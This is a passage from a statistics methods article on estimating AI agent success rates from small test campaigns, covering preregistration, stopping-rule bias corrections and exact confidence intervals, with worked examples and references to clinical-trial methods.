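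Registration also makes it harder to change the plan without disclosing it. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the chance of five or more successes in seven planned runs rises from 23% to 54% if the team repeats the whole campaign twice and publishes the best of the three. A team could still do this after registering its plan publicly, but it would have to hide two campaigns that the plan didn't include.

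Registration does not remove the rule's bias, which the team still has to correct, or any drift in the model during the campaign.

A registration record is stronger evidence when an outside party keeps it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) relied on the dates in its own code repository and acknowledges that this is weaker than an outside registry. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) was stricter, and its software would not start any experiment unless the protocol file exactly matched the committed version. It is also useful to record times as well as dates. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested a coding agent with and without reminders of its earlier findings, discloses that it settled the form of its main analysis five minutes before committing the first results. Readers may find that uncomfortably close, but the study's timed log lets them judge for themselves.

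### Vaccaro's template and the objections to it

Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the fullest recent case for registration. It mainly covers behavioural experiments, in which language models play economic games or respond to moral dilemmas, but most of its argument applies to any test of an agent.

Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust until they like the result. Several apply directly to small campaigns. A team can vary the number of runs and report selectively, retry failed responses, or change its retry policy if retries help the score. It can also decide after the fact whether a refusal counts as a failure, remove runs as outliers, give the agent a larger token budget, or leave pilot runs out of the report. Each may look reasonable on its own, so outsiders rarely notice them.

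To show how much such choices can matter, she tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. She varied the model, instructions, questions and other details to produce 2,430 defensible set-ups. Depending on the set-up, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse.

Her template asks researchers to commit to these matters before collecting data:

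- the exact model version, settings, token limits, time limits and retry limits, with every prompt word for word
- the pilot history, including how many prompts and models the team tried and whether the results shaped the plan
- the main outcome, its analysis, and the treatment of refused or malformed responses
- for staged designs, the rule that leads from one stage to the next, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%
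- a signed statement that data collection has not begun

Staged designs matter most for stopping rules. Vaccaro allows a pilot to determine the sample size if the team writes down beforehand how the pilot will determine it. A small team can therefore register "five runs, then five more if fewer than four succeed" and remain consistent with the purpose of registration.

Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need registration more than expensive ones, because cost doesn't discourage people from trying every variation. She is replying to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. She points out that analysing published studies is also nearly free, yet registries for such reviews are now widely endorsed.

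Her reply is convincing about what the original team might do, but Horton and colleagues still have a point about readers, who can rerun a one-dollar task a hundred times and ignore the team's seven runs. Their objection assumes that reruns are cheap, which isn't true for agents that work for hours and use 100 million tokens. Registration is most useful when nobody else will pay to repeat the campaign.

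Another objection is that researchers can explore freely and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's answer is the pilot history. She admits that dishonest researchers can lie about it, but a specific false statement on a public record is riskier than saying nothing, especially if the team also publishes its raw outputs. This seems about right, since registration protects well against forgetfulness and wishful thinking but only moderately against fraud.

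Vaccaro argues that published code lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't reveal earlier attempts. She is responding to machine-learning researchers who would rather rely on open code than on preregistration. She acknowledges that planning takes effort and that a team may have to report an analysis it later regrets. Her template lets a team depart from its plan if it discloses and justifies the changes.

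### Stopping rules in 2026 registrations

*Adversarial Test-Hardening* registered the simplest kind of stopping rule. It planned one run in each of 15 cells, covering three experimental conditions on five pieces of software. A valid result was final, and the rule did not allow stopping early if the results looked significant. One cell kept breaking down, so before the fifth attempt the researchers logged a new rule that the cell would count as missing if that attempt also failed. It did, and they left the cell empty. They added this rule late, but they recorded it before the outcome of the fifth attempt. Without it, they could have kept trying until they got a result they liked.

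*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) is a better guide to writing a cap, although it studies machine-learning training methods rather than agents. It repeated its training runs with different random seeds and registered a plan to add seeds up to a limit of eight. If the results were still too variable with eight seeds, it would report an inconclusive result rather than a negative one. It also disclosed that the researchers had looked at the main result after three seeds, before adding more under the registered rule.

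A team that wants more data than it planned for, perhaps because it ended at 5 of 7, can register a second campaign and leave the first one's estimate unchanged. *One Run Is Not Enough* did the same. After comparing 48 pairs of runs and seeing the result, it registered 50 further tasks as a separate extension with its own main test. It kept the first result and judged the extension separately.

### The fields to register

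A registration for a small campaign can fit on one page. It starts with the estimand, the quantity the team wants to estimate. This should be the probability of success on one attempt at a named task, unless the team wants the probability of at least one success in several attempts. The agent version comes next, in enough detail for another team to rebuild the set-up.

The success test needs as much care as the stopping rule, because a scoring fault can distort the success rate far more than optional stopping does. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examined 4,320 runs on τ-bench in which the scoring program read the database after another step had overwritten it with the correct answer. Fixing this cut the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. In *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a smaller detail also affected the results: one way of collecting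 a coding agent's changes missed some of them and understated certain models' success rates by up to 7 points.

If a language model does the scoring, the team should first check whether it scores the same material consistently. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) registered a requirement that a model acting as judge reach 0.99 agreement when it ranked the same material again the next day. Agreement was 0.78, and the campaign ended there. They estimate that a pilot about 2% of the study's size would have shown that the requirement could not be met. A few pilot runs can also show that a target of five successes is unrealistic. The team should report those runs and exclude them from the estimate of the success rate.

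A team should state what counts toward its cap. Zhu and Zhang planned 3,312 calls to a model in one campaign and set a hard limit of 3,632 that included retries and failed connections. A team that caps only completed runs could keep restarting runs indefinitely. A spending limit can also act as a cap. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, lists a credit limit on one of them among the three departures from its plan that changed what the data could show.

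Exclusions are the hardest field to write. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* required the known correct solution to pass three baseline runs on every task before accepting the comparison. On one task the solution failed once. The registered rule did not allow this, and the study neither dropped the task nor repeated the run, so it declared the whole extension inconclusive. This was honest, but it sacrificed the extension, which a rule for replacing a faulty task, written beforehand, might have saved. A small campaign needs to settle in advance whether to exclude runs that hit a provider outage or a timeout, since the choice changes the success rate.

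Last, the team registers the estimator and interval, which must both match the stopping rule. If it leaves them open, it can choose between reporting a 71% and a 67% success rate after seeing the results.

### An entry for the 5-of-7 campaign

The team could have registered the following before its first run. The limits and the pilot are invented for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The probability that one run of the agent succeeds at the attached task under the set-up below. |
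| Agent version | The model identifier, harness version, prompts, tools and settings are in the attached file. Each run may use up to 5 million tokens and two hours. Nobody changes the set-up during the campaign. |
| Success test | The attached script checks the files that the agent leaves at the end of a run. Its verdict is final. |
| Pilots | The team made three runs with an earlier prompt, and one succeeded. These runs do not count. |
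| Stopping rule | The team makes one run at a time, each in a fresh container, and stops at the fifth success. |
| Cap | The campaign has at most 20 scored runs and 25 starts, including excluded ones. |
| At the cap | The team reports that the agent missed the target, with all successes and runs. It adds no runs under this registration. |
| Exclusions | The team excludes a run only if the provider's service fails before the agent's first action, and lists every such case. A run that reaches its token or time limit is a failure. |
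| Estimator | If the fifth success comes at scored run N, the estimate is 4/(N − 1). Otherwise it is successes divided by scored runs. The team also reports the raw rate. |
| Interval | The team reports an exact 95% interval calculated for this stopping rule, using the attached code. |

The two-part estimator is unbiased over all campaigns that follow the main rule, including those that end at 20 scored runs. A team that used only the first part would have no estimate for a campaign with four successes in 20 runs, and might be tempted to continue until it got a fifth.

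The cap of 20 runs is a compromise between cost and the chance of missing the target of five successes. An agent with p = 50% reaches the target in about ten runs on average and misses it within 20 runs only 0.6% of the time. An agent with p = 30% misses it 24% of the time, so a campaign that reaches 20 runs without five successes is evidence of a weak agent.

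## Correcting the estimate for the stopping rule

A team that stops at a target number of successes can remove the bias by reporting (r − 1)/(N − 1), which turns 5 of 7 into 67%. A more general form gives an unbiased estimate for almost any stopping rule that a team writes down in advance. But the corrected estimate is sometimes less accurate than the raw rate, and for one common rule the correction is so large that few teams would want to report the result.

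### Leaving out the last success

The formula goes back to Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*. It follows from the distribution of N, since the campaign stops at run n with probability C(n − 1, r − 1) · pʳ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. To find the average of the corrected estimate, multiply this probability by (r − 1)/(n − 1) and add up over all n. The fraction merges with the binomial coefficient:

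(r − 1)/(n − 1) · C(n − 1, r − 1) = C(n − 2, r − 2)

Each term of the sum is therefore

p · [C(n − 2, r − 2) · pʳ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a campaign with a target of r − 1 successes stops at run n − 1. Such a campaign is certain to stop eventually, so these probabilities add up to 1 and the average is p. The proof works only for a target of at least two successes.

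Haldane also gives an approximate variance, r(N − r)/(N²(N − 1)). For 5 of 7 that is 0.034, so the standard error is about 18 percentage points. Mendo and Hernando note that (r − 1)/(N − 1) has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator at every value of p.

### Counting the possible orders

Girshick, Mosteller and Savage published the general method in 1946. Bibbona and Rubba (2011), in *Boundary crossing Random Walks, clinical trials and multinomial sequential estimation*, restate its estimate as a ratio of two counts. The denominator is the number of possible orders of successes and failures that would have ended the campaign where it ended, and the numerator is the number of those orders that begin with a success.

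The example campaign ended at run seven with five successes. The last run had to be a success, and the other four could fall anywhere among the first six runs, which gives C(6, 4) = 15 possible orders. If the first run is a success, three more must fall among the next five, which gives C(5, 3) = 10 orders. The estimate is 10/15, or 67%, as before.

The method works because every campaign makes a first run, whatever its stopping rule. Scoring that run as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure therefore gives an unbiased, if very crude, estimate of p. Any particular order of s successes and f failures has probability pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, so all orders that lead to the same ending are equally likely, whatever p is. The share of these orders that begin with a success is therefore the average first-run score among campaigns with that ending. Replacing each campaign's first-run score with this average removes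 a lot of noise and leaves the overall average at p. Statisticians call this step the Rao–Blackwell method, and *An improved estimator of the mean for a sequential binomial sampling plan* (1987) uses it for a family of rules that includes the target count.

The answer depends on which orders the rule would have cut short. Here is the same 5 of 7 under four rules:

| Stopping rule | Orders that end at 5 of 7 | Orders that begin with a success | Estimate |
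|---|---|---|---|
| Seven runs, whatever happens | 21 | 15 | 71% |
| Stop at the fifth success | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| From the fifth run on, stop when the raw rate is at least 70%, with a cap of ten runs | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Stop when successes lead failures by three | 9 | 5 | 56% |

Under the third rule, a team that stops at 5 of 7 must have had exactly three successes in its first five runs, because four successes would have made it stop there. The estimate is therefore 3/5.

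The method needs a definite stopping rule. If a team stops when it feels it has seen enough, nobody can list the orders that would have ended the campaign earlier. The method also needs the binomial model to hold, because the orders are equally likely only if p stays constant and the runs are independent.

The campaign must also be certain to end, a property statisticians call being closed. Any cap guarantees this. For plans without a cap, Sinha and Bhattacharyya, in *Some Further Aspects of Sequential Estimation of 1/p*, cite a sufficient condition. Roughly, a plan is closed if the number of different success counts at which the campaign would still be running after n runs grows no faster than √n. A target count of five easily meets this condition, because only the five counts from 0 to 4 keep the campaign going. The last rule in the table, which Bruss and Paindaveine studied for p of 50%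 or more, is not closed if p is lower. In 70% of campaigns, an agent with p = 40% never gets three successes ahead, so the 56% estimate is unbiased only if p is at least 50%.

Whether another unbiased estimate could exist depends on a further condition, which Bibbona and Rubba trace to a 1947 paper by Savage. After any number of runs, the success counts at which the campaign continues must form an unbroken range. A rule that stopped after a middling first batch but continued after a very good or very bad one would violate this condition. The first three rules in the table and the two designs worked out below all meet it and are certain to end, so each has exactly one unbiased estimate. A team that dislikes that estimate can't choose another without accepting some bias.

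It is easy to make mistakes when counting orders by hand. *Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation* (Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha, 2020) works through a plan that tosses a coin until three heads or five tails appear, but two entries in its table are wrong. For three heads and four tails, the table gives an estimate of 1 instead of 1/3, and for three heads and three tails it gives 3/5 instead of 2/5. At p = 50%, the estimates weighted by the probability of each outcome should average 50%, but those in the printed table average 61%. A team that writes its own code should run the same check at two or three values of p.

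The method can also estimate the chance of several successes in a row, which matters for agents that have to work every time. To estimate p², take the share of possible orders that begin with two successes. In the example this is 6 of 15, or 40%, whereas squaring the corrected 67% gives 44%. But the method soon breaks down for longer series. A campaign that stops at its fifth success and lasts seven runs cannot begin with five successes, so its unbiased estimate of p⁵ is zero.

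### Three successes or five runs

Chen (2008), in *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling*, observes that almost everyone who samples up to a target count also sets a maximum sample size. Chen keeps the raw rate as the estimate and chooses a target and maximum large enough to hold its error within a stated margin. A small campaign can't run enough trials for that, but it can count the possible orders of its successes and failures.

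Suppose a team stops at its third success or after five runs, whichever comes first. The campaign can end in six ways. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the last column gives the average number of campaigns out of 32 that end in each way.

| Result | Orders | Begin with a success | Raw rate | Corrected | Campaigns in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 67% | 6 |
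| 3 of 5 | 6 | 3 | 60% | 50% | 6 |
| 2 of 5 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40% | 10 |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 5 |
| 0 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

For a campaign that reaches the target, the corrected estimate is 2/(N − 1), the same formula as without a cap. A campaign that hits the cap without reaching the target keeps its raw rate, because with two or fewer successes, no order of the five results could have ended it early.

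At p = 50%, the corrected estimates add up to 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 16 over the 32 campaigns, an average of exactly 50%. The raw rates add up to 17.1, an average of 53.4%.

The correction changes if a team also stops at the third failure, which could save runs because three successes in five are then out of reach. Under this rule, a campaign with two successes and three failures always ends on a failure, so its two successes can fall anywhere among the first four runs, and the corrected estimate is 50% instead of 40%.

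### Extra runs after a poor first batch

The corrections are much larger under the extension rule (five runs, then five more if fewer than four succeed):

| Result | Raw rate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 60% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 57% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 46% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 39% |
| 3 of 10 or fewer | unchanged | unchanged |

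A team can reach 8 of 10 in only one way, with three successes in the first batch and five in the second. The first batch then has ten possible orders, six of which begin with a success, so the corrected estimate is 60%. For 7 of 10, the first batch had either three successes (50 orders across both batches, 30 of which begin with a success) or two (10 orders, 4 of which do). In total, 34 of the 60 orders begin with a success, so the corrected estimate is 57%.

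These estimates look odd. An agent that has just succeeded five times in a row gets the same estimate it would have had without those five runs. Two teams with a raw rate of 80% get estimates 20 points apart, and the team with more data gets the lower one. A team that had fixed ten runs in advance and seen the same results would report 80%. Some statisticians reject corrections like this on principle. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2026) cites the stopping rule principle, which holds that "the same data should yield the same evidence" whatever rule ended the experiment.

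The 60% is still right as part of an average over all campaigns. If p is 60%, about a third of campaigns stop after five runs, and their estimates average 84.6%. The method leaves those estimates unchanged because the rule never stops a campaign before the fifth run. For the overall average to be 60%, the corrected estimates for the other two thirds must average 47.5%. Their raw rates average 53.7%, which is already too low, and the correction lowers them further to offset the high estimates from the lucky campaigns that stopped early.

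A reader who knows that a campaign went to ten runs may reasonably want an estimate that is right on average for such campaigns. *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* (Porcher and Desseaux, 2012) describes one for cancer trials that continue to a second stage. It starts from the second batch, which the stopping decision could not affect. Among the orders of results that have the observed total and would have led to a second batch, it takes the share in which the first run of that batch succeeded. This gives 100% for 8 of 10 and 83% for 7 of 10. The estimate for eight successes in ten runs is therefore 60% if the team wants to be right on average over all campaigns, 80% if it ignores the stopping rule, and 100% if it wants to be right on average over extended campaigns only.

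Porcher and Desseaux recommend the last kind when an analysis covers only trials that continued. This suits their designs, which stop early only after poor results, because researchers mostly want estimates for drugs that pass the first stage. In an agent campaign with the extension rule, a team extends the weaker first batches but would report the others too. Because the results depend so much on the method, "3 of 5, then 5 of 5" is more informative than any single percentage.

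### Less bias, sometimes more error

Being right on average doesn't make an estimate close to p in a given campaign. The usual measure of closeness is the root mean squared error: square the error of each imagined campaign, take the average, and then take the square root. It combines bias and random scatter. For a target of five without a cap, the two estimates compare as follows, in percentage points:

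| True success probability p | Bias of the raw rate | Error of the raw rate | Error of (r − 1)/(N − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +4.5 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| 50% | +4.9 | 17.5 | 17.4 |
| 70% | +3.8 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| 90% | +1.5 | 11.2 | 12.9 |

The correction makes estimates more accurate for weak agents and less accurate for strong ones. It lowers every result except a perfect one, which widens the gap between perfect campaigns and the rest. When p is high, perfect campaigns are common, and the extra spread adds more error than removing the bias takes away. The three-or-five design shows the same pattern. At p = 50%, the correction cuts the error from 26.4 points to 24.8, but at 80% it increases the error from 19.2 to 21.8.

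Bibbona and Rubba found a similar pattern by simulation. They generated 10,000 random walks in which each step could go up, down or sideways, and each walk stopped when it reached a height of ten. With a 40% chance of an upward step and a 30% chance of a downward one, the raw share of upward steps averaged 43.6%. The unbiased estimate averaged 40.0% and had a smaller mean squared error. When the chances were 70% and 10%, the unbiased estimate had a slightly larger mean squared error than the raw share. They conclude that the choice of method has to depend on the case.

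Another limit is that five successes in five runs still give an estimate of (5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 100%, although an agent with p = 70% does this well in 17% of campaigns. No unbiased estimate could be lower, because when p is very close to 100%, almost every campaign is perfect, and an estimate below 100% for perfect campaigns would be too low on average. A team with 5 of 5 learns more from the one-sided 95% lower bound, which is 55%.

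With a target of one success, the method fails because it can only return 0% or 100%. If the first run succeeds, the only possible order begins with a success, so the estimate is 100%. If the first success comes later, the only possible order begins with a failure, so the estimate is 0%, even though the agent has just succeeded. These estimates average p, but at p = 50% their error is 50 points, compared with 37 for the raw rate. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) takes the view that an unbiased estimator should not be used in practice if its error is substantially larger than its rival's, which is clearly the case here. A team that wants to estimate p should set a target of at least three successes.

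Mendo and Hernando judge estimates by a different standard, the chance of landing within a chosen factor of p, whatever the value of p. For a factor of two and a target of five successes, their formula gives 4.62/(N + 1), with a guaranteed chance of about 87%. With 5 successes in 7 trials, the estimate is 58%. The guarantee is useful when successes are rare and p could be 1% or 4%, but a factor of two is too wide to tell us much about an agent that succeeds most of the time.

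### Corrections from small clinical trials

Statisticians who work on early cancer trials face the same bias and have compared many ways to correct for it. One family of methods estimates the bias and subtracts it from the raw rate, but the bias depends on p, which is unknown. In 1986, Whitehead proposed estimating p as the value at which the average raw rate would equal the observed one. Guo and Liu simplified this in 2005 by calculating the bias as if p were equal to the observed raw rate, then subtracting that bias from the raw rate.

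For 5 of 7 under the target-count rule, the unbiased estimate is 66.7%, Whitehead's method gives 67.4%, and Guo and Liu's gives 67.7%. The median-unbiased estimate, which aims to be too high as often as it is too low, is about 69%. These four corrections differ by at most about two points, so the choice among them hardly matters here.

Under the extension rule it matters a great deal. The averages and errors in this table are for an agent with p = 60%.

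| Estimate | Value for 8 of 10 | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 80% | 64.1% | 19.3 points |
| Guo and Liu's | 77% | 61.2% | 18.9 points |
| Unbiased | 60% | 60.0% | 19.5 points |

Guo and Liu's method removes about 70% of the bias and has the smallest error of the three. It corrects 8 of 10 to 77%, which a team could defend. The correction depends only on the raw rate, so 4 of 5 also becomes 77%. For an extension rule, this method looks like the better choice, provided the team registers it in advance and says that a little bias remains.

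Inao and Yokota (2023), in *Exact sequential single-arm trial design with curtailment for binary endpoint*, tested a design for rare cancers that is very close to a capped target count. One version enrolls at most 22 patients and stops at the sixth response or once six responses are no longer possible. They simulated 10,000 trials for each scenario, with true response rates from 5% to 60%. Guo and Liu's estimate tended to have the smallest bias and error, ahead of the raw rate and the median-unbiased estimate. Inao and Yokota also derived the unbiased estimate for their design but left it out of the comparison, so the simulations do not show whether it is better than Guo and Liu's.

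Porcher and Desseaux did include it. In their comparison of two-stage trials, the unbiased and bias-adjusted estimates both performed better than the alternatives when the trial recruited as many patients as planned. They recommend the unbiased one, partly because it still performed well when recruitment differed from the plan. Their trials had larger batches than most agent campaigns, though, and in larger batches no single result determines the first-stage outcome as completely as 8 of 10 does here. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, a review, warns that in some designs results close to a stopping boundary can produce unreasonably extreme adjusted estimates, and a first batch of 3 of 5 is only one success short of stopping.

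Most trials still report the raw estimate, even though these methods exist and regulators' guidance asks for little or no bias in the main estimate. In *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*, Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026) say there is no consensus on which adjustment to prefer. One defence of reporting the raw estimate is that its overall bias is usually small. The overestimate among trials that stop early can be large, but Asikanius and colleagues cite work by Freidlin and Korn showing that it is usually not much larger than in comparable successful trials of fixed size.

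The extension rule supports that argument. At p = 60%, campaigns with ten runs fixed in advance that report 80% or more average 83.1%, close to the 84.6% for campaigns that stop after five. Most of the excess over 60% therefore comes from looking only at good results. A reader who picks out impressive reports will see it under any stopping rule, and correcting for the rule cannot remove it.

### When the correction is worth making

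Under the target-count rule, the correction lowers the raw rate by (N − r)/(N(N − 1)). For 5 successes in 7 runs, this is 4.8 points, about a quarter of Haldane's standard error of 18 points. A bias that size relative to the standard error adds about 3% to the root mean squared error. In general, the correction divided by the standard error is roughly √((1 − p)/r), so it falls below a tenth once the target exceeds 100 × (1 − p) successes. For an agent with p = 70%, that threshold is 30 successes, or about 43 runs.

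For a single short campaign, the choice between 71% and 67% matters much less than the width of the interval around either estimate, so no decision should depend on which one is used. If a manager would deploy the agent at 71% but not at 67%, seven runs are too few to decide.

The correction matters more when someone averages the raw rates of many campaigns, because averaging doesn't remove the bias, or when someone compares campaigns that followed different stopping rules. Suppose two agents both have p = 70%, and one team makes ten runs while the other stops at the fifth success. The second agent's raw success rate will be almost 4 points higher on average, only because of the stopping rule. Subtracting one from both its success count and its run count before dividing removes that advantage.

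## Putting an interval around the rate

After five successes in seven runs, an exact 95% interval for p runs from 29% to 96%. Either an agent that fails two times out of three or one that hardly ever fails could produce this result. The limits barely depend on whether the team fixed the number of runs or the number of successes. A team that wants to stop whenever it likes needs a wider interval, about 22% to 98%.

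### A fixed number of runs

Take a team that planned seven runs and got five successes. The textbook interval uses the normal curve. It starts at the raw rate p̂ and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 5 successes in 7 runs, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 38% to 105%. The impossible upper limit is a sign that the normal curve fits seven runs badly. Perfect records cause a worse problem because the standard error is then zero. Five successes in five runs give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the agent could never fail. If the true success rate is 90%, about 48% of seven-run campaigns are perfect and the interval misses the true rate each time, so its coverage is 52% instead of 95%.

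The Wilson interval, from 1927, also uses the normal curve but takes the standard deviation from each candidate value of p instead of from the raw rate. It keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard deviations of p̂. With S successes, F failures and z = 1.96, the limits are

(S + z²/2 ± z · √(SF/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

The 95% Wilson interval is 36% to 92% for 5 of 7 and 57% to 100% for 5 of 5. Its limits always stay between 0 and 100%, and its coverage is usually close to 95%, though this isn't guaranteed. With seven runs and a true success rate of 97.5%, coverage is only 84%, because the interval for 6 of 7 ends at 97.4% and only a perfect record gives an interval that contains the true rate.

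Clopper and Pearson's exact interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. For five successes in seven runs, the lower limit is 29.0%, the true success rate at which five or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is 96.3%, the rate at which five or fewer would have that probability.

The exact interval misses p only if the result falls in one of two tails, each with a probability of at most 2.5%. Coverage is therefore at least 95% for every p. It is often much higher, because the number of successes is a whole number, so the tails rarely add up to the full 5%. With seven runs and a p of 70%, coverage is 99.6%. Guaranteeing at least 95% for every p makes the interval wider than necessary for most values of p.

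For 5 of 5, the exact interval is 48% to 100%. A team that only wants to know how low p could be can put the whole 5% into the lower tail, which gives the 55% bound from the earlier table of straight successes. It should decide this before seeing the data. The same one-sided bound for 5 of 7 is 34%, or 37 points below the raw rate. The gap is much smaller in larger tests. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, measured how often a language model's most frequent answer was acceptable, using up to 500 questions per benchmark. The one-sided exact bounds were 1.5 to 8.5 points below the estimates.

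### When the fifth success ends the campaign

The target-count rule needs a slightly different calculation. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, give it for rare events such as failures of self-driving cars, where an engineer may run simulations until enough failures have turned up. The number of runs N is now what varies, so it defines the two tails:

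- at the lower limit, P(N ≤ 7) = 0.025
- at the upper limit, P(N ≥ 7) = 0.025

Both limits can be computed from events in a fixed number of runs. Reaching the fifth success by run seven is the same event as getting at least five successes in seven planned runs, so the lower limit stays at 29.0%. The campaign needs seven or more runs exactly when the first six include at most four successes, so the upper limit is the fixed-sample limit for 4 of 6, which is 95.7%, instead of the 96.3% for 5 of 7. The unbiased estimate, 4/6, also leaves out the final success.

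Accounting for a target-count rule leaves the lower limit of the ordinary exact interval unchanged and can only reduce the upper limit. The ordinary interval therefore still has at least 95% coverage if someone overlooks the rule and reports it.

The stopping rule thus moves one end of the interval by 0.6 points and the estimate by 4.8 points, both small compared with the interval's width of 67 points.

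Bai and Lam compared five kinds of interval under both designs. They found that the exact interval's coverage never falls below the stated level, while coverage of the normal and Wilson intervals can. They also derived two new intervals, one from Chernoff's inequality (a bound on tail probabilities) and one from the Berry–Esseen theorem (a bound on the error of the normal approximation). Both guarantee the stated coverage but are so wide that Bai and Lam advise against using them in practice. They recommend the exact interval when coverage must be guaranteed and Wilson's otherwise.

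Their simulations used an event with a probability of one in a million, which makes the normal interval look better than it would in an agent campaign. The first row of this table gives their coverage figures for a target of five. The other rows give exact coverage for the same target at success rates more typical of agents.

| True success probability p | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
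| One in a million | 95.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 70% | 81% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 90% | 40% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| 97% | 14% | 86% | 98.8% |

The normal interval gets worse as the agent gets better, because perfect records become common. An agent with p = 97% succeeds five times in a row in 86% of campaigns, and in each of those campaigns the normal interval shrinks to a single point. Five hits in a row almost never happen when the event is rare, so this problem did not arise in the simulations. The exact interval is the safe choice for a small agent campaign.

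### Caps and extra runs

An exact interval depends on which possible results count as better than the one observed. With seven planned runs, six successes are clearly better than five. With a target number of successes, reaching it in fewer runs is also better. Under an extension rule, it is harder to say whether 8 of 10 or 4 of 5 is stronger evidence of a good agent.

*Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that clinical trials have this problem whenever they can stop early, because a result then consists of both a stopping point and an outcome. Statisticians have to rank the possible results before they can calculate an exact interval, and different rankings give different intervals. A supplement to *Two-stage single-arm trials are rarely reported adequately* (2020) adds that a method must specify an interval for every combination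 of successes and patients the trial could end with. A team can meet that requirement by registering the code that calculates all of these intervals.

Adding a cap on runs to a target count barely complicates the interval. For their 22-patient cancer trial with a target of six responses, Inao and Yokota ranked the possible results from least to most favorable, starting at 0 of 17 and going through 5 of 22, 6 of 22 and 6 of 21 up to 6 of 6. The same ranking method works for the example campaign with its cap of 20 runs. The interval for 5 of 7 stays at 29.0% to 95.7% because the cap changes neither tail. A campaign that ends with 4 of 20 gets the ordinary exact interval for 20 runs, 6% to 44%.

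In Inao and Yokota's simulations, the ordinary exact interval had more than 95% coverage in every scenario, even though it ignores the stopping rule. Two exact methods that account for the rule also had more than 95% coverage throughout. Inao and Yokota also tested the mid-p method, which counts only half the probability of the observed result in each tail. It gives narrower intervals, such as 32% to 94% for 5 of 7 under the target-count rule, but its coverage sometimes fell to about 92%.

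The choice of ranking has a much larger effect under an extension rule. Suppose again that a team makes five runs, then five more if fewer than four succeed:

| Method | 8 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exact interval, ignoring the rule | 44% to 97% | 28% to 99% |
| Exact, with early stops ranked highest | 28% to 95% | 28% to 99% |
| Exact, with results ranked by raw rate | 28% to 99% | 28% to 99% |

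Both rankings reduce the lower limit for 8 of 10 from 44% to 28%. The tail that sets this limit now includes every campaign that stopped at 4 of 5 or 5 of 5, and a weak agent reaches those scores fairly often. The five straight successes in the second batch therefore barely raise the limit. The same oddity pushed the unbiased estimate for 8 of 10 down to 60%.

Robertson and colleagues warn that standard intervals often have too little coverage after an adaptive trial. American guidance says researchers should present such intervals with caution, and European guidance requires methods whose coverage is known in advance. Here, the ordinary exact interval is conservative enough to avoid the problem. Adding up the probabilities of every possible ending shows that its coverage under this extension rule is at least 95.7%. A team could therefore reasonably register the method that gives 44% to 97%,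 which is simpler and gives the second batch more weight. It should first do the same calculation for its own rule, because coverage may fall below 95% with more batches or more frequent looks at the results.

### Stopping at will

With enough looks, the interval's slack no longer keeps the error rate below 5%. Suppose a team calculates the ordinary exact interval after every run and may stop at any time. If p is 50%, the interval excludes p at some point during the first 20 runs in 10.7% of campaigns, and this figure approaches 100% as the runs continue. A team that stopped when the interval excluded 50% could therefore report a wrong interval more than twice as often as the stated 5%.

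A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, and with 95% probability all of them contain p. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) traces the idea to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis and to Abraham Wald's work on sequential analysis. When each run either succeeds or fails, the calculation needs only factorials and one inequality.

The method tests each candidate value of p against a rival forecast. Take a candidate of 20%. If it is correct, one particular order of five successes and two failures has a probability of 0.2⁵ × 0.8², or about 0.0002. The rival forecast doesn't pick a value. It calculates the same probability for every success rate q between 0 and 1 and takes the average, which statisticians call a beta-binomial mixture:

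∫₀¹ qˢ(1 − q)ᶠ dq = S! · F!/(n + 1)!

In this formula the exponents are the numbers of successes and failures. For five successes and two failures, the average is 1/168, or about 0.006. Dividing it by the candidate's probability gives the score against that candidate after n runs:

Mₙ(p) = [S! · F!/(n + 1)!] / [pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ]

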